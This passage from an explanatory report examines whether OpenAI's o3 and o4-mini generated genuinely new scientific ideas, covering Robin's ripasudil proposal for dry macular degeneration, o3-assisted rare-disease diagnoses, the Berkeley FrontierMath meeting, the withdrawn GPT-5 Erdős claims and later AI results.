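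Novelty is also less subjective than the commentary suggests, provided the judges read the same papers. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two experts compared 51 ideas, most of them AI-generated, with the most relevant papers and rated each idea novel, moderately novel or not novel. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Four of their eight disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper, and only two because they differed on how much a subtle contribution counts. However, the two experts worked together on the study, and scientists from different fields would probably agree less.

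OpenAI's unnamed scientists apparently judged novelty by their own impressions, a weaker test than systematically comparing the ideas with published work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, also recommends reporting how many ideas a system generated, which Brockman did not do, and how people selected the ones experts saw.

Using AI judges does not yet solve the problem. In *rTaste* (2026), two much newer models searched the literature and judged 415 proposed experiments. One found 387 of them distinct from existing work and the other found 298, and their agreement was 0.27 on the same scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models' judgements of 1,381 research ideas with those of human experts. The models gave similar reasons to the experts but often reached different verdicts.

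RAND's argument is hardest to rebut on who deserves credit for an idea. After a researcher has passed an idea back and forth with a model many times, it can be impossible to say whose it was, and no experiment will settle that. Yin's Potts result, which predates o3, is an example. Anyone can check the proof, but people can still reasonably disagree about how much of the discovery to credit to o3-mini-high.

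## Ideas from o3 and o4-mini that were put to a test

An AI system built on o4-mini proposed drugs that biologists then tested on cells, and physicians followed up possible diagnoses from o3. In May 2025, mathematicians spent a weekend trying to find problems o4-mini couldn't solve, though this tested its answers more than its ideas.

### Robin and dry macular degeneration

The retinal pigment epithelium is a layer of cells behind the light-sensing cells of the eye. It engulfs and digests debris, a process called phagocytosis. It does this less well with age, and especially poorly in people with age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The dry form of the disease is more common and has few treatments.

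In May 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, announced that its AI system Robin had found a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration. The candidate was ripasudil, an eye drug that blocks the enzyme rho kinase (ROCK) and is approved in Japan for glaucoma.

Robin combines several AI models, including o4-mini, which summarised the literature and generated the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked them (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). The researchers gave Robin the name of the disease, and it reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. The top-ranked proposal was to make the retinal cells engulf more debris. Robin then used about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs that might do this.

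Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs. Claude compared 300 of them, chosen at random, and a statistical model turned the results into a strength *s* for each drug, so that the chance of drug *i* beating drug *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

This way, a drug doesn't lose its place just because it faced strong rivals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model wrote Claude's instructions based on how human experts had judged such pairs. When the experts saw the same pair again, they chose the same drug only 61% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude. Choosing at random would give 50%, so an expert's first impression of such an idea is rather unreliable.

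FutureHouse's researchers then tested the top five candidates on a laboratory line of human retinal cells. They treated the cells for an hour, added beads that glow only after a cell has swallowed them, and three hours later measured how brightly the cells glowed. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to what retinal cells clear away in the eye, but the researchers chose beads because they were available.

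A ROCK inhibitor called Y-27632 worked. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and the measurements showed a threefold increase for *ABCA1*, the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. The researchers then tested ten drugs from a second round of proposals, and ripasudil did best.

How well ripasudil did is less clear. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, but a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The human subtracted background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that there was very little of it, so this can't explain the gap. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Robin's figure as 1.89, so the drug probably somewhat less than doubled phagocytosis. The cells also received ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the experiment doesn't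 show that ripasudil is the stronger drug.

It is also uncertain whether o4-mini produced every suggestion. Ghareeb and colleagues describe its role in a streamlined version of Robin, but they ran the experiments with an earlier version. OpenAI released o4-mini about five weeks before the preprint appeared, and the cells needed more than a week of preparation for each experiment. FutureHouse may have worked very fast or had early access to the model, or another model may have generated some of the first candidates.

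### Was the ripasudil idea new?

The idea has the same structure as Swanson's about fish oil. Robin had found a paper showing that Y-27632 increased phagocytosis in sluggish retinal cells, and it connected this finding to other papers that linked poor phagocytosis to macular degeneration. The connection crosses fields only modestly, since both literatures are about the eye.

Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the "wet" form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye, and for other retinal diseases. The new idea was to use them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, thought anyone in the field would have recognised this as a meaningful hypothesis.

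FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration, and that the idea would have been very hard to reach without its AI agents. But it conceded that this was not a "move 37", a reference to a startling move that the AI program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match. Both sides may be right, since fish oil for Raynaud's also looks obvious once somebody has put the two findings side by side.

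*Nature* published the work in May 2026. That month, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues updated *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) to say that they had also validated results in retinal cells from human donors. They described a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. They believed nobody had proposed that mechanism before, which would make KL001 a more original idea than ripasudil.

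All of these tests were on cells. Nobody could call fish oil a treatment for Raynaud's until it had helped patients in a trial, so Ghareeb and colleagues went too far when they wrote in their abstract that they had identified "a novel treatment".

### Diagnoses for unsolved cases

The largest test of o3's suggestions involved rare genetic diseases. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI gave o3 Deep Research 376 unsolved cases, and physicians confirmed diagnoses in 18 of them (4.8%). *NEJM AI* published the study on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes it in detail.

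For each case, the researchers gave the model standardised codes for the patient's symptoms and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. They asked it for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it. At least two people reviewed each candidate explanation. It counted as a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed the variant, and the clinical team gave the family the result.

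The team had first refined its method on solved cases. In one set, the model found the correct gene and variant in both runs for 48 of 51 cases, but it did so for only 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. Catherine Brownstein, a co-author of the study, told Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, that in a trial on 20 solved cases, one answer that had seemed wrong was a second diagnosis the clinicians had missed.

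Among the unsolved cases, the team reached diagnoses in 10 of 100 neurodevelopmental cases but in only 2 of 200 sudden unexpected deaths of children, where a single gene was less likely to be the cause. One of the team's diagnoses was for a woman named Kyra, whose muscles had begun to weaken when she was nine. A genetic counsellor called her with the result about a week before her 28th birthday.

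Someone elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. This is still a useful result, since specialists had already examined many of the cases repeatedly, and other studies that re-examine such difficult cases also report single-digit gains.

### How many leads were false

The researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused. Alan Beggs, an author of the study who directs the hospital's centre for rare diseases, said in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) that the model usually named two to six possible genetic changes for a case, "and maybe none is the right answer".

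If it did so in all 376 cases, it named roughly 750 to 2,250 changes, and between one in 40 and one in 125 of them led to a diagnosis. The estimate is loose, partly because the prompt asked for a single cause. But even with one candidate per case, only about one in 21 would have been confirmed.

Half a dozen candidates with reasons attached still save a lot of searching, because a human analyst faces up to 10,000 variants in each case after the usual filtering. The model's confidence scores also helped. In the solved cases, they averaged about 86 out of 100 when the model was consistently right and 42 when it was wrong or gave no answer. This is reassuring because o3 often guessed in OpenAI's own tests.

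However, the reviewers could see these scores while they judged the candidates. Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country told Spichak that, in her recent study, doctors tended to trust an AI's judgement even when new clinical information showed it was wrong. Laboratory confirmation protects patients if a reviewer is persuaded by a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't help if the reviewer dismisses the right one because the model gave it a low score.

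### What was new in the diagnoses

A diagnosis is a hypothesis about one person, so it can change that person's life without adding to scientific knowledge. In several of these cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful. The model contributed by matching scattered facts to the right patient.

In one case, the model inferred a genetic deletion that was not in the table the researchers had supplied. The patient was a child with early psychosis and heart, immune and developmental problems. The model suggested, based on a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22, that a piece of the chromosome was missing, which would explain all the symptoms. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion, which causes DiGeorge syndrome, a condition doctors already knew about.

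The study's most original idea concerns vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their pigment. One patient had a small deletion in a gene called *S1PR1*. The model combined findings from structural biology, immunology and genetics to suggest that the deletion might both reduce pigment production and help immune cells persist in the skin. This is much like the connections between fields that The Information's testers described. Brownstein said she was "speechless", and researchers are now investigating whether the deletion really causes vitiligo. If confirmed, the idea would matter more to science than the study's other ideas, and those confirmed so far are mostly new only to the patients.

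### The mathematicians' meeting in Berkeley

On May 17 and 18, 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, to write problems that o4-mini could not solve. The dates come from Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, held the meeting to finish the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark and offered $7,500 for each problem the model failed to solve.

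Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, described testing o4-mini in Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. He gave it a problem that he said experts would recognise as an open question, "a good Ph.D.-level problem". The model spent two minutes on the relevant literature, then tried a simpler version of the problem to learn from it. About ten minutes after it started, it gave a correct answer and added that no citation was necessary because it had computed the number itself. Ono said this was "what a scientist does" and called it "frightening".

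The problem may not have been "open" in the sense mathematicians normally intend, a question that nobody has answered. Participants were supposed to write problems that they could solve themselves, because otherwise they would have had trouble marking the model's answers. Ono may have known an unpublished solution, in which case the model's answer was already known to someone in the room.

The group did find ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the model scored 6.3% on the finished tier in July 2025, the best result of any model. Several leading models scored zero. The low score does not contradict Ono's amazement, because Epoch AI had paid mathematicians for problems that o4-mini failed.

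Ono and Yang Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences also worried that people would trust the model too much. Yang Hui He joked that, besides proof by induction and proof by contradiction, o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation". The participants were experts on the problems they had written, a great advantage that a biologist asking the model about fusion would not have.

The Berkeley meeting is good evidence of o4-mini's mathematical ability, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can find a research question. Ono chose the question, knew it was worth asking and could tell when the answer was right. o4-mini did have a sensible idea while solving it, which was to try a simpler version first. But to propose an idea in The Information's sense, such as a new experiment, a model has to choose the question and judge whether it is worth asking, and nobody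 can check its suggestion until the experiment is over.

### When OpenAI's leaders expected new insights

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman forecast novel insights from AI in 2026, which put that ability after o3. He wrote that 2025 had brought agents that could do "real cognitive work". He had o3 in mind, since the essay names it as a product of hard-won research.

He did write that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that the tools OpenAI had built would "help us find further scientific insights". That phrase describes people finding insights with the tools' help, which is a weaker claim than Greg Brockman's at the launch.

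In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, presented GPT-5 as the model that was already making researchers more productive, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after o3 and o4-mini. Weil thought it worked best as a sparring partner, not an oracle, and said OpenAI wanted it to present its ideas as suggestions. The change was probably gradual rather than a breakthrough in one month. A national laboratory scientist had already called o1-preview a "smart sounding board" in 2024, after the fusion capsule test, and OpenAI (2026) quoted Weil as saying that AI was "increasingly being used as a scientific collaborator".

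### The Erdős problems

Weil had a reason to be modest. In October 2025, he and others at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of them. The claim relied on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks the problems. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and the executives deleted their posts.

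The solutions the model found were not new, and the people who announced them had not checked whether they were. Finding them was still useful, because some were hard to find and a mathematician could have wasted months solving the same problem again.

They also had better grounds for believing a result was new than most scientists who brainstorm with a chatbot, because they were working on precisely stated problems and relying on a specialist's list, yet they were still wrong. An early tester without such a list needs a literature search even more. The search must cover every field the idea draws on and older papers that describe the same thing in different words. A model trained on those papers can easily repeat an idea from one of them without citing it.

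### What later models have done

By late 2026, AI had produced results that pass these checks. In May, it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had expected the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart on a plane to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved a chemical reaction used in medicinal chemistry.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in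 which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so Altman's forecast for 2026 was right.

These results settle the general question of whether AI can produce new knowledge, and they make The Information's story sound less far-fetched than it did in April 2025. But they came from later models, and a model's success in 2026 doesn't show whether o3 had many good new ideas, a few or none. Developers had more than a year to improve their training methods in between, and mathematics was always the field in which reasoning models were likely to improve fastest. Finding out what o3 could do would require giving o3 itself the testers' questions, checking whether its answers were already in the literature, and running experiments to test the new ones.
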